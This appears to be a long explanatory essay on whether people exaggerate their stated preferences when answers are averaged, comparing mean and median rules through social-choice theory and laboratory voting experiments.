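# Do people state more extreme preferences when they know their input will be averaged?

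## What counts as an exaggerated preference, and how it could be detected

Groups often settle on a number by averaging, as when committee members each propose a budget or judges each give a score. The method is easy to explain and gives every answer the same weight. It also lets someone who would like a higher result raise the average by asking for more than they want. Economists and political scientists study this as a form of strategic voting, which means casting a vote that differs from one's true preference to get a better result.

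Erickson and Cerpa (2012), in *Thermovote*, tested a heating system that let 39 people in a university building vote by phone or website on how warm they felt, from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). In the main version, software averaged the latest votes every ten minutes and adjusted the heating accordingly. The occupants liked the system, but the researchers reported evidence that some people were "over-inflating" their discomfort to give their own preference more weight.

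Showing that people answer differently when they know their answers will be averaged requires a comparison. Two natural ones are what the same people would say if the group combined its answers some other way, and what they would say if nobody had mentioned any use for the answers.

This matters to AI developers, who now ask members of the public how AI models should behave and must then combine the answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of an evaluator who thinks an AI-written answer deserves a 3. By misreporting, the evaluator can lower the average rating from 5 to 4, whereas the median stays at 6 whatever they do.

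### Peaks, reports and rules

In an example from *Strategy-proof Thermal Comfort Voting in Buildings* (Zhang, Lam and Wang, 2014), three people share a room. A's favourite temperature, or *peak*, is 23 °C, B's is 25 and C's is 26. A preference is *single-peaked* if outcomes get worse the further they lie from the peak on either side, so A prefers 24 to 25 and 25 to 26. Single-peakedness doesn't determine whether A prefers 21 or 24, because they lie on opposite sides of 23. A person's *report* is the temperature they ask for, and a *sincere report* is one equal to their peak.

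An *aggregation rule* turns the reports into one result. The *mean rule* averages all the reports. The *median rule* takes the middle report in order of size or, with an even number of reports, usually the average of the middle two. If A, B and C all report sincerely, the mean rule sets the thermostat to 24.7 and the median rule sets it to 25.

If A instead asks for 21, the mean drops to 24, which A likes better. A request for 18 would bring it to exactly 23. Under the median rule, neither request changes the result, because 25 is still the middle number. A could shift the median only by asking for more than B does, which would make the room warmer. Economists call a rule *strategy-proof* if no one can ever gain by misreporting their preference. With single-peaked preferences, the median rule is strategy-proof but the mean rule is not.

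A's request for 21 °C is a *strategic exaggeration*, meaning a report moved beyond the peak to pull the group result towards the peak. Exaggeration depends on the gap between report and peak, not on how extreme the report looks. A is exaggerating even though 21 °C is an ordinary temperature, whereas someone who honestly wants 100 on a scale from 0 to 100 looks extreme but has no room to exaggerate. The direction of exaggeration also depends on what everyone else reports. A person with a peak of 60 has reason to report a higher number if the others average 40, and a lower one if they average 80.

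Averaging offers this opportunity as a matter of arithmetic, but Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that people won't necessarily take it. Whether they do will depend on how much they know about the others' answers, and on whether they care about being truthful as well as about the result.

### Four reasons an answer can look extreme

An office worker who votes +3 on the temperature may be very hot, or may be only slightly warm and exaggerating to move the average. The vote may also be an *expressive answer*, which a person gives for the satisfaction of saying it or to show an identity, rather than to affect the result. For example, the worker may want to complain that management never listens.

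Some people show what psychologists call extreme response style, which *Mixture Random-Effect IRT Models for Controlling Extreme Response Style on Rating Scales* defines as a systematic tendency to select the end points of a scale. Researchers generally assume that this tendency doesn't depend on the question's content and stays stable over time, which makes it measurable. *Generalized tendency to make extreme trait judgements from faces* measured it by asking participants how far they agreed with 16 unrelated statements, such as "I am a homebody", on a scale from 1 to 6, and counting the share of answers that were a 1 or a 6.

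On a single occasion all four voters produce the same +3. They should react differently, though, when the circumstances around the question change.

| Source of the extreme answer | Rule changes from mean to median | Expected answers of others change | One answer counts for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme view | No change | No change | No change |
| Strategic exaggeration | The reward for it disappears | Size changes; direction flips if the others' average crosses the peak | Takes a larger exaggeration, for a smaller gain |
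| Expressive answer | No change | Little change, unless the others are the audience | As extreme as before, or more so |
| Habit of ticking the ends | No change | No change | No change |

The table's "no change" entry for the person with an extreme view assumes that hearing what others think does not persuade them. If it does, their preferred outcome has changed, and the new report is as sincere as the old one. The table also cannot distinguish an extreme view from a habit of ticking the ends of the scale, because the two rows are identical. Answers to unrelated questions can help distinguish them, because the habit should show up there too. The habit probably also has less effect on a scale in degrees or euros than on one running from "cold" to "hot".

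The median cell is weaker than it looks because the median rule removes the reward for exaggerating without penalizing it. Someone whose peak lies above the median can report any number above the median without changing the result. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, found more truthful votes under a median-based rule than under the mean rule, but voters who could not improve the result still often reported something other than their peak. If people exaggerate strategically, switching to the median should therefore reduce exaggeration, but it may not eliminate it.

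Group size alone is a poor test for strategic exaggeration, because people in larger groups have to exaggerate more to get the result they want but have less reason to bother. Suppose someone wants a result of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the others' answers average 50. In a group of two, they can bring the average to 60 by reporting 70. In a group of five, they have to report 100. In a group of a hundred, even reporting 100 raises the average only to 50.5, compared with 50.1 for a sincere 60. Strategic behavior could therefore produce either more or less extreme answers as groups grow.

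The prediction is clearer for expressive answers. Demanding 100 for the pleasure of it has no downside when the demand will change nothing, but it may have one when it sets the temperature the person has to sit in.

### Why the true preference stays hidden

Measuring exaggeration requires knowing both the number a person most prefers (their peak) and the number they report, but outside a laboratory researchers normally get only the report. Voting datasets tend to contain either people's preferences or their strategic votes, seldom both. Questions with a factual answer have the same problem. If visitors to a fair guess the weight of an ox, weighing it shows how accurate each guess was, but not whether the visitor believed the number they wrote down.

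One way to detect exaggeration is to ask people whether they voted truthfully. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations. A Field Experiment*, had students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology divide 100 euros between a campus bicycle workshop and a campus garden. They accept that votes alone cannot reveal who voted truthfully, so they followed the vote with a questionnaire asking students whether they had voted for the split they really preferred and, if not, what that split was. However, someone willing to misstate a preference in a vote may also be willing to misstate it in a questionnaire.

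A more basic problem is that a person's true peak can be ambiguous. One student gave his as an even split, because he saw no argument that one project was better for the community than the other. He expected the workshop to get 70 euros, so a strategic vote to pull the result back toward an even split would have given it nothing. He voted to give it 80, explaining that he would probably never use the garden. Whether his peak is 50 or 80 seems to depend on whether "prefer" means what he thinks is fair or what he would like for himself, and a better questionnaire would not settle that.

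### What different kinds of study can show

Researchers have three main ways to detect exaggeration when they can't observe a person's true preference. The easiest is to look for suspicious patterns in a system that people already use, as Erickson and Cerpa did. In one zone of their office, most votes were "cold", but there were too many "hot" votes to dismiss as outliers. They suggested that a minority who did not want the temperature to rise might be voting for the opposite extreme to cancel out the majority. They also suspected that people use the scale differently, so that one person's "slightly warm" is another's "hot".

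The researchers cannot tell from their data which of these explanations is right. The votes in question come from the first week, when the heating ran on a fixed schedule. The researchers used them to design the next week's schedule, but the votes did not yet steer the heating, so voters had less to gain from exaggerating than they did later. The researchers also stored no identifiers with the votes, to protect privacy, which makes it hard to check whether the "hot" votes came from one person who always votes that way. This kind of observation has strengths, since the voters had to live with the temperature and the system ran for five months in one room. It can show that people with something at stake give extreme answers, but it can rarely show why.

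Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of unknown peaks by using *assigned preferences*. The experimenter gives each participant a peak and pays them more the closer the group result comes to it. In *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues spread participants' peaks along a line from 0 to 20, let each participant vote for any number on it, and took the average as the outcome. In the laboratory study by Puppe and Rollmann, 120 people in groups of five divided 100 units among three projects. A participant whose group landed exactly on their assigned split earned 200 points, worth two euros. If two units went to the wrong project, the payment fell to 105 points. Half the participants voted under the mean rule and half under the median-based one, and in some rounds they knew the peaks of the other four group members.

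Here the experimenter can measure each person's exaggeration exactly and can vary the rule and the information about others separately, as the table above requires. But an assigned number isn't the participant's opinion, so participants have no identity to express through it and no reason to feel that misreporting it is a lie. Their payment also depends only on the result. If people fail to exaggerate even under these conditions, they probably have not understood the incentive. If they do exaggerate, this shows that they can work out what to do when money depends on it, but not that they exaggerate views they actually hold.

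Randomly assigning people with real preferences to different rules fills part of that gap. For the vote on the workshop and the garden, Puppe and Rollmann invited 510 students in 30 groups of 17 and assigned half of them at random to the mean rule and half to the median rule. They did not know any student's peak, but random assignment should give both halves roughly the same mix of extreme views, expressive voters and people who habitually tick the ends of a scale. A wider spread of votes under the mean rule would therefore suggest that the rule caused it. They detected no such difference.

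A null result like that could have several explanations. The students may have voted sincerely under both rules. A modest effect may have gone undetected, since only 140 of the 510 students voted. Some may also have exaggerated under the median rule, where doing so usually does the voter no harm, and that would narrow any gap between the two groups. Because voting was voluntary, the comparison also depends on similar people choosing to vote under each rule. Turnout was 29% under the mean rule and 26% under the median rule, which is not a statistically significant difference. Sincere voting is the simplest explanation, but I don't think the comparison of votes can establish it by itself.

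The comparison with a question that has no stated use is harder to interpret. In *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2007) asked how a rational person would answer a survey about their preferences. According to *The international handbook on non-market environmental valuation* (2011), they first divide questions into consequential and inconsequential ones, based on what respondents believe. Someone who believes that their answer will affect nothing has no selfish reason to prefer any answer, including the honest one. A survey with no stated use is therefore a doubtful baseline for sincerity. If its answers differ from those people give when they expect averaging, the cause could be strategy in the averaged survey or self-expression in the other. An experiment that randomly assigned people to a mean, a median or no stated use would help separate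 these causes, provided it also asked the last group what they thought would happen to their answers.

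## Why averaging rewards exaggeration

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton wrote in *Nature* about juries that must agree on damages and committees that must agree on a grant. He objected to averaging the members' figures because the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in Karl Pearson, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, chapter *Statistical Investigations*). If four jurors propose £100 and the fifth proposes £1,000, the average is £280. If the fifth proposes £10,000, the average is £2,080.

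Galton's cranks may well believe in their figures, but a juror with ordinary views can notice how much influence a crank has and propose an extreme figure too. A juror who thinks £150 is right and knows that the other four will each propose £100 can get an award of exactly £150 by proposing £350.

### How much to ask for

The £350 comes from a formula that works for any group under the mean rule. With n members, the result is one member's report plus the sum of the others' reports, all divided by n. Setting this equal to the member's peak and solving for the report gives:

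best report = n × peak − sum of the others' reports

The report that would bring the average to a person's peak can fall outside the scale. If the scale runs from 0 to 100 and that report is above 100, the best available report is 100, because any lower report leaves the average further below the peak. If it is negative, the best report is 0. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, give the same rule for groups in which some votes count more than others.

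Equivalently, a member should overshoot their peak by n − 1 times the gap between that peak and the average they expect from the others. In a group of five, someone with a peak of 60 who expects the others to average 55 should overshoot by 20 and report 80. In a group of nine, the same person should overshoot by 40 and report 100, the end of the scale.

The table shows what happens in larger groups when the others average 50.

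| Group size | Smallest gap between peak and others' average that makes 100 the best report | Gain for someone with a peak of 60 from reporting 100 instead of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 points | 8 points |
| 20 | 2.5 points | 2 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.05 points | 0.04 points |

Both columns shrink in proportion to 1/n. In a group of 1,000, nearly everyone's best report is 0 or 100, but choosing it hardly improves the result for any of them.

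### When everyone does it

The formula takes the others' reports as given, but the others may be exaggerating too. The usual approach is to look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of reports where nobody can get a better result by changing only their own. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that the mean rule always has an equilibrium and that only one equilibrium result is possible.

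The proof also shows what people report in equilibrium. Suppose the equilibrium result is 60. Anyone with a peak above 60 who reports less than 100 could move the result closer to their peak by reporting a slightly higher number, so they must all be reporting 100. For the same reason, everyone with a peak below 60 must be reporting 0. Only someone whose peak is exactly 60 can report a number in between. If no two people share a peak, at most one person reports anything other than 0 or 100.

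Suppose five people have peaks of 52, 56, 60, 64 and 68. They first report sincerely, then in each round everyone switches to the best report given the others' previous reports. After one round their reports are 12, 36, 60, 84 and 100. After six rounds they are 0, 0, 100, 100 and 100, and nobody wants to change.

The result is 60, the same as sincere reports would have produced, so exaggeration has not harmed the decision. But it has destroyed most of the information in the answers. Five people who were within 16 points of each other now look like two who want 0 and three who want 100. The person with a peak of 60 reports 100 only because that brings the average to 60. If their peak were 58, they would report 90, and the result would be 58.

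Exaggeration does change the result when some people have more room to exaggerate than others. With peaks of 10, 85, 88, 90 and 95, sincere reports average 73.6. In equilibrium, the first person reports 0 and the other four report 100, which gives an average of 80. The first person can lower their report by only 10 points, which lowers the average by 2, while the other four can raise theirs by a total of 42 points, which raises it by 8.4.

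A quicker way to get these results is to take the median of the n peaks and n − 1 fixed points that divide the scale evenly. For a group of five, the fixed points are 20, 40, 60 and 80, which are the averages when one, two, three or four people report 100 and the rest report 0. In the second example, the nine numbers are 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 85, 88, 90 and 95, and their median is 80.

A group could also use this shortcut as its rule, by asking for everyone's peak and adding the fixed points itself. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) calls this the uniform phantom mechanism, because the fixed points act like the votes of imaginary people. The mechanism is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked, so the group would get the same result from sincere reports as it gets from strategic averaging.

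Renault and Trannoy point out that, at the equilibrium under the mean rule, no group of voters can agree on different reports that would leave all of them better off. In the second example, the four people with high peaks are already pushing the average up as far as they can, and the fifth has nobody to ally with.

### How far the result can drift from the true average

In a large group's equilibrium on a scale from 0 to 1, everyone with a peak above the result reports 1 and everyone with a peak below it reports 0. The average is then the share of people who report 1, so the result equals the share of people whose peak is above it. If 62% of people want more than 0.62, the result is 0.62.

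Renault and Trannoy used this to work out how far strategic voting can move the result from the average peak. Call the result y. A share y of the people have peaks of at least y, and the others have peaks of at least 0, so the average peak is at least y × y. In the other direction, the people above the result have peaks of at most 1 and those below it have peaks of at most y, so the average peak is at most y + (1 − y) × y. If μ is the average peak, rearranging gives:

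1 − √(1 − μ) ≤ y ≤ √μ

When the average peak is 0.5, the equilibrium result must lie between about 0.29 and 0.71. A group comes close to the upper limit if 71% of its members want 0.71 and the rest want 0. Sincere reports would average about 0.5. In equilibrium, the 71% all report 1 and get the 0.71 they want, while the others can't pull the average down because they already report 0.

A drift of 0.21 is large for a budget or a thermostat. Renault and Trannoy still think the bound favors averaging, because the median can be anywhere from 0 to 1 when the average peak is 0.5. Suppose 60% of a town want all of its school money to go to one kind of school and 40% want all of it to go to another. The median gives all the money to the majority's choice, while the mean splits it 60 to 40. Nobody can exaggerate in this case because everyone's true preference is already at an extreme.

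The case for averaging is weaker when most people want something close to one end. With an average peak of 0.1, the result can be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.32, so strategic voting could triple the average. People who want 0.3 have far more room to exaggerate than people who want 0.02. Even when the average peak is closer to the middle, the mean rule can land further from it than the median does. In one of Renault and Trannoy's examples, 60% of the peaks are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and the other 40% are all at 0.4. The average peak is 0.28 and the median is 0.33, but strategic averaging gives 0.4.

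One remedy is to limit how much people can ask for. When taxpayers can choose where their money goes, Renault and Trannoy treat the tax as a form of averaging in which each payer's vote is weighted by the tax they pay. Spain, Italy and Portugal cap the share of income tax that people can direct. France lets firms divide a compulsory training tax among schools and colleges as they like, and firms, particularly small ones, typically give it all to one institution. This fits the prediction of all-or-nothing votes, but it is weak evidence that firms are acting strategically, because a small firm might do the same out of loyalty to a local college or to save paperwork.

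### Several decisions at once

If a group averages its members' answers to several unrelated questions, the formula applies to each question separately. A shared budget is harder, because asking for more money for one project means asking for less for another.

Suppose five people divide 100 units among three projects. One of them wants a split of 50, 30 and 20, and the others' average is 40, 40 and 20. Applying the formula to each project gives 90, −10 and 20. The voter can't request −10, and replacing it with 0 brings the total to 110, so they have to cut ten units from the other two projects. Reporting 90, 0 and 10 gives an average of 50, 32 and 18, while reporting 80, 0 and 20 gives 48, 32 and 20. Which is better depends on whether the voter minds more about missing their ideal on the first project or the third. Knowing the voter's ideal split is therefore no longer enough to determine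 their best report.

### When nobody has announced a formula

Officials who consult the public seldom promise to adopt the average answer. Kawamura (2007) observes in *Constrained Communication with Multiple Agents* that a local authority may ask residents whether they agree with a vague proposal and decide the details after seeing how many do. Officials who suspect exaggeration can use this freedom to discount the extreme answers, but residents can anticipate the discount.

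*Communication for Public Goods* (Kawamura, 2008) analyzes this situation with a model of "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and do not bind the person who receives them. In the model, each resident's peak is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and their dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the decision and their peak. The organizer wants to make residents as satisfied as possible overall, and so does best by averaging their own corrected estimates of the peaks instead of the numbers residents state.

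If the organizer took the answers at face value, residents would exaggerate just as they do under the mean rule. If the organizer instead treated an answer of 100 as 80, residents who would have said 80 would have a reason to say 100. Kawamura proved that with two or more residents there is no equilibrium in which the organizer can infer every resident's exact peak from their answer.

Answers can still carry some information, and Kawamura worked out how much for a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". With a single resident, who has no one to outweigh, each answer can cover a fifth of the range of peaks. With five residents, his formula implies that everyone with a peak below about 47 on a scale from 0 to 100 answers "strongly disagree" and everyone above about 53 answers "strongly agree". Fewer than 6% of people give one of the three middle answers. The organizer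 should then take "strongly agree" to mean an average peak of about 76, compared with 90 when there is only one resident.

As the group grows, the five-point scale works almost like a yes-or-no question, so Kawamura suggests asking a yes-or-no question in the first place. Suppose the organizer asks residents whether they want more than 50. Someone with a peak of 60 would like to answer "yes, far more", but the only alternative to "yes" is "no", which would pull the decision the wrong way. They and everyone else therefore answer truthfully, whatever the size of the group. The organizer can read each "yes" as 75 and each "no" as 25. The answers don't distinguish a resident who wants 55 from one who wants 95, but in a large group the five-point scale would have hidden most of that difference anyway.

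*Kohei Kawamura on designing and interpreting customer reviews* applies the same reasoning to online ratings. Five-star systems attract disproportionate numbers of one-star and five-star reviews, and Kawamura sees YouTube's switch from stars to "like" and "dislike" as a way to remove the temptation to exaggerate. Another possible explanation for the extreme ratings is that people with mild opinions don't bother to write reviews.

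Yes-or-no questions work in Kawamura's model partly because the cutoff in the question, 50, is also the average everyone expects. If residents expected the others to average 70, someone who preferred 60 would want to bring the decision down, and might deny wanting more than 50. A yes-or-no question prevents people from overstating how much they want something, but not from lying about which side they are on. In *Truth in Consequentiality*, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) set out conditions under which yes-or-no survey questions give people no reason to misreport, rather than assuming that people always answer them honestly.

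*A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2008) describes a model by Meirowitz in which two candidates study a poll before choosing their platforms. If the poll asks only which candidate people prefer, the answers carry some information, but some respondents try to shift the platforms by naming a candidate they would not vote for. If it asks people for their ideal policy and the candidates see the average, in some equilibria every respondent claims to be as extreme as possible.

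Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, found that honesty can break down in large polls even when each answer is a simple yes or no. Their respondents have information about the world as well as political leanings. Imagine a mayor who asks residents whether crime is rising in order to decide how many police to hire. One resident has seen no sign of rising crime but would like somewhat more police than the mayor would. In a poll of five people, a false "yes" might persuade the mayor to hire more police than even this resident wants, so the resident is safer telling the truth. In a poll of a thousand, one false answer changes the decision too little to overshoot, so the resident has a reason to lie.

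In their large polls, people whose politics are close to the mayor's answer truthfully, and the rest answer according to their politics. As the poll grows, the share of truthful people shrinks but their number keeps rising, so a moderate mayor who understands how people are answering can still learn the truth. A mayor who simply counts the answers gets a biased estimate and the wrong margin of error.

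Kawamura (2013), in *Eliciting information from a large population*, showed that when a survey's organizer does not know how preferences are distributed, even an arbitrarily large sample cannot reveal the true distribution, because people exaggerate more as each answer counts for less.

### What the argument takes for granted

All of these models assume that people answer to get a result close to their own peak. The formula does not describe people who answer only to express a view, or who have no stake in the result. Others may care about the result but want it to reflect what the whole group thinks. For example, someone who believes the fairest room temperature is the average of everyone's honest preferences would defeat their own purpose by exaggerating.

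The models also assume that people have some idea of what the others will say. Suppose someone in a group of five has a peak of 60 and thinks the others are equally likely to average 40 or 80. If they knew which, they would report the top of the scale for 40 or the bottom for 80. If they don't know, and they mind large misses much more than small ones, as in Kawamura's model, their best report is their true peak, 60.

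This protection varies from person to person. Someone with a peak of 95 can be fairly sure that the others' average is lower, so they know to exaggerate upward, but they have only five points of room. Someone with a peak of 60 has far more room but may not know which way to exaggerate. The incentive should therefore be strongest for people who have room and know the direction, such as someone who wants 70 in a group known to favor low numbers.

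People may also use their own preference as a clue to everyone else's. In Kawamura's version of the model with an unknown distribution, someone with a peak of 60 takes it as a sign that the group leans high and expects the others to average 55. In a group of five, this lowers their best report from 100 to 80. In a group of 100, their best report is still 100, because one report moves the average too little to close even a five-point gap. Renault and Trannoy likewise report that in large groups the equilibrium result approaches the same number whether or not voters know each other's peaks.

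The assumption that matters most in large groups is that people do not mind misreporting. In a group of n people, someone with a peak of 60 who reports 100 moves the average by 40/n points. If they would accept an average a tenth of a point further from their peak to avoid saying something false, they have no reason to exaggerate once the group has more than 400 members. The same goes for someone who finds it too much trouble to work out a strategy.

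Peters, Ehlers and Storcken (2004), in *Threshold Strategy-Proofness*, call a rule threshold strategy-proof if, in a large enough group, nobody can gain more than a small amount by voting for something other than their favorite outcome. They proved that a rule that treats all voters alike meets this condition exactly when each person's influence shrinks to zero as the group grows. The mean rule meets it because, in a group of n people, one report can move the result by at most 100/n points. The median rule does not, since one person can move the median from 0 to 100 if the others are evenly split between 0 and 100. The median's resistance to strategic voting depends on single-peaked preferences, which their definition does not require.

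In a large group, then, almost everyone should report 0 or 100 if misreporting has no downside for them, but even a small downside should make almost everyone sincere. In a group of 1,000, no single report can move the result by more than a tenth of a point, but if everyone exaggerates, the result can end up 21 points from the true average.

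## Laboratory experiments with assigned preferences

In theory, nearly everyone who votes under the mean rule should report the top or bottom of the scale. Experiments with assigned preferences can test whether people do. Marchese and Montefiori (2011) ran the first such experiment in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*. Participants voted on how much of a public good (something everyone in a group shares, such as street lighting) to provide, and the group got the average of their votes. Theoretical models at the time differed on how far people would bias their votes. Participants misreported only moderately, and the results fell between the average of their true preferences and the strategic prediction.

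A result in the middle could mean that everyone exaggerates a little, or that some people exaggerate as much as they can while others don't exaggerate at all. The difference matters when correcting for exaggeration, since shrinking every answer by the same proportion would only make sense in the first case. Two later experiments suggest that people's behavior is more complicated than either explanation.

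### How many people exaggerate fully

In the experiment by De Sinopoli and colleagues, 168 students in groups of 21 chose numbers from 0 to 20, and the result was the average. Each student earned 20 points minus the distance between the result and their own assigned number, and each point was worth 15 cents. Half of the students knew that each number from 0 to 20 was assigned to exactly one member of their group. The other half knew only that a computer had drawn the assigned numbers at random and that several people might share one. In equilibrium, everyone with a number above 10 reports 20, everyone with a number below 10 reports 0, and someone with a 10 reports 10.

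Among the students who knew how the numbers were spread, 44.4% of votes were for the predicted end of the scale and 8.9% were sincere. These figures leave out students with a 0, 10 or 20, for whom the sincere and strategic votes are the same. Someone choosing at random would pick their own number about 5% of the time, so some sincere votes may have been made by chance. More than a third of the students never voted for their own number in 25 rounds.

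Nearly half of the votes fit neither description. Counting votes that missed by one raises the shares to 48.9% strategic and 14.2% sincere, but still leaves more than a third unexplained. Some of these voters may have exaggerated part of the way, and others were probably trying things out.

The students had very little money at stake. If the other 20 votes averaged 10, a student assigned an 11 could earn about six cents more by reporting 20 instead of 11, and only one round in five counted toward payment. They still misreported a great deal, so they must have felt almost no reluctance to do it.

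In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) gave participants a stronger incentive. Each vote had a fifth of the weight in dividing 100 units among three projects, and a participant's payment fell steeply as the result moved away from their assigned split, or peak. Sixty people voted under the mean rule. Each group worked through three sets of peaks, with five rounds in which participants knew only their own peak and three in which they knew everyone's. After each round, they saw the result and their earnings, but not the others' votes.

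Under the mean rule, 35.8% of votes exactly matched the equilibrium the researchers had calculated in advance, although participants could split 100 units among three projects in 5,151 ways using whole numbers. 48.5% of votes matched the equilibrium or came close. Excluding participants whose best strategy was to vote sincerely, only 5.7% of votes were sincere. No group reached the result that sincere votes would have produced in any of the 288 rounds under the mean rule.

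In both experiments, a large minority of votes matched the theory's prediction exactly, and very few were sincere. Shrinking every answer equally would be a poor correction because it would also shrink the sincere answers, and the organizer of a real vote can't tell them from the exaggerated ones.

### First answers and practiced answers

These totals combine answers from beginners with answers from people who had been practicing for much of an hour. People who take part in a public consultation usually answer once and rarely find out how their answer affected the result, so the early rounds are a better guide to what they would do.

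De Sinopoli and colleagues divided their experiment into five phases of five rounds. In the first phase, students got a new number every round and saw no results. About a quarter of the votes were fully strategic, and the share did not rise with practice over the five rounds.

In the next three phases, each student kept the same number for five rounds and saw the group's average after each one. The table shows the share of fully strategic votes among students who did not know how the numbers were spread.

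| Phase | First two rounds | Last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First number with results shown | 30% | 51% |
| Second number | 39% | 60% |
| Third number | 46% | 58% |

The share of strategic votes rose within each phase and fell when students received a new number. A student who had understood the rule would not have had to relearn it, because the same reasoning supports reporting 20 with a 14 and 0 with a 5. Many students had probably just noticed that a higher vote brought the result closer to their number, and later had to discover that a lower vote did the same when their number was low. In the last phase, when the numbers changed every round, strategic votes were slightly less common than in the phase before, even though the students had by then seen the results of 15 rounds.

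Students who knew that the group held every number from 0 to 20 did not fall back significantly when their number changed. Knowing the spread may have helped them see the general principle, because they could work out that the average would be close to 10 and that everyone else was on one side of it or the other.

Participants in Puppe and Rollmann's experiment became less sincere in much the same way. When they did not know each other's peaks, 21.1% of votes under the mean rule were sincere in the first round and 2.3% in the fifth. The 21.1% figure probably understates how often real beginners vote sincerely, because it covers the first round with each of three sets of peaks. By the third set, participants had already played at least ten rounds.

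*Voting over Resource Allocation*, Rollmann's doctoral thesis, describes an earlier experiment on the same problem with a similar pattern. Under the mean rule, ninety people cast 125 sincere votes that were not their best strategy, and 73 of these came in the first of the five rounds with each set of peaks. Those 73 were more than a fifth of the first-round votes, while the other 52 were only about 4% of the later ones.

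Participants could improve their votes without being told the others' preferences or individual votes. From their own vote and the average, they could work out the total of the other four votes and then choose the vote that would have been best against it. In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, 46.9% of votes under the mean rule from the second round on were the best response to the others' votes in the previous round.

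Repeated rounds also give participants reasons to misreport that a single vote does not. Some participants said afterward that they had voted against their own interests in one round to mislead the others and earn more in the next. Some of the misreporting in the later rounds may therefore have had little to do with averaging.

Some real decisions resemble the later rounds more than others. The office workers whose votes adjusted the heating every ten minutes had months to learn from what happened when they asked for more warmth. Someone who fills in a questionnaire about a city budget is in the position of a student in the first phase. If the laboratory is a fair guide, roughly a quarter of such people would immediately choose an end of the scale for strategic reasons. Perhaps a fifth would state their exact preference, though this figure comes from the budget experiment, where an answer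 counted as exact only if all three numbers matched the person's preference.

### What makes the best report easier to find

Students with numbers near the ends of the scale exaggerated most. In the version where De Sinopoli and colleagues told students how the numbers were spread, students with numbers from 1 to 3 or 17 to 19 cast fully strategic votes 58% of the time. The share was 44% for numbers from 4 to 7 or 13 to 16, and 23% for 8, 9, 11 or 12.

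The payments should have produced the opposite pattern, because the students who exaggerated least had the most to gain from it. If the others averaged 10, a student with a 12 who reported 20 could raise the average by 0.38. A student with an 18 could raise it by only 0.10, because they had less room to exaggerate.

Different expectations about how others would vote don't explain the pattern. In the first phase, students guessed the average of the other votes, and their guesses did not depend on their own number. Many students who expected an average of 10 still voted for the middle, and some voted for the opposite end. The researchers suggest that people are drawn to vote for the result they expect, and that students near the center lose less money by doing so.

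That explanation requires students to be uncertain about the others' votes. If the others average exactly 10, moving a vote from 10 to 20 benefits a student assigned 11 as much as one assigned 18. But the others might average 12, and then a student assigned 11 who reports 20 would push the average further from 11. A student assigned 18 can be nearly certain which way to pull the average. The pattern supports the idea that people exaggerate when they know which direction to pull, and that having room to exaggerate matters less.

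A student with an 18 who reports 20 may just be rounding or may like the ends of scales, but the researchers would still count this vote as fully strategic. The rate of deliberate exaggeration among students near the ends is therefore probably lower than 58%.

Exaggerating was also harder when the best report was not the obvious one. In one set of peaks that Puppe and Rollmann used, all five participants wanted the third project to get the most money, between 55 and 70 units. One of them wanted a split of 30, 15 and 55. If three others ask for 100 units for the third project, it will get at least 60, which is more than this participant wants. In the equilibrium, they should therefore ask for 100 units for the first project, their second favorite, instead of making the obvious exaggeration and asking for 100 units for the third.

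Only 10.8% of the votes with this set of peaks matched the equilibrium, although 27.8% were the best response to the previous round's votes. If all five participants had voted to give everything to their favorite project, the third project would have received 100 units, even though nobody wanted it to have more than 70. Rollmann reports that in 47% of the rounds with these peaks under the mean rule, at least one project got more than any participant wanted or less than any participant wanted. This happened in 52% of rounds when participants knew each other's peaks and in 44% when they didn't.

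In theory, when people exaggerate on a single scale, no change to the equilibrium outcome would make everyone better off. That guarantee did not hold for these groups because their members exaggerated crudely. The risk is especially high for people who agree on what matters most, since they all exaggerate in the same direction and each expects someone else to push back.

The evidence is mixed on whether people exaggerate more when they know other people's preferences. De Sinopoli and colleagues found almost no difference overall. Among students who knew the spread of numbers, 44.4% of votes were fully strategic, compared with 44.0% among those who did not. This was a weak test, because students who weren't told the spread could still guess that randomly drawn numbers would average about 10, and their best report was the same either way.

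Puppe and Rollmann did find that participants under the mean rule voted sincerely less often, and matched the equilibrium more often, when they knew everyone's peaks. Their votes were also about 16 units further from their own peaks, summed over all three projects. However, the rounds with full information always came after the rounds without it, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of knowing others' peaks from the effect of practice.

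In De Sinopoli and colleagues' averaging experiment, the roughly 38% of students who had taken a course in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, were more likely than the others to vote strategically. Women were less likely to do so than men, and this gap was about as large as the one associated with the course.

The researchers suggest that women may have been more reluctant to lie, which would fit other research on honesty. But this explanation doesn't fit well with their instructions, which asked students to choose a number, not to state their preference, so a student with a 14 who chose 20 was not lying. The experiment does not show why women exaggerated less, and the same gap may not exist in real votes.

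### Dishonest votes that cost nothing

The same researchers also tested the median, under which nobody with single-peaked preferences can gain by misreporting, and found that most people misreported there as well. The low rates of sincerity under averaging are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that averaging makes people misreport.

De Sinopoli and colleagues recruited another 84 students for a version in which the result was the median of the 21 votes. It otherwise matched the version where students knew how the numbers were spread. Sincere votes rose to 19.6%, about twice the share under averaging, but four in five votes still differed from the student's own number.

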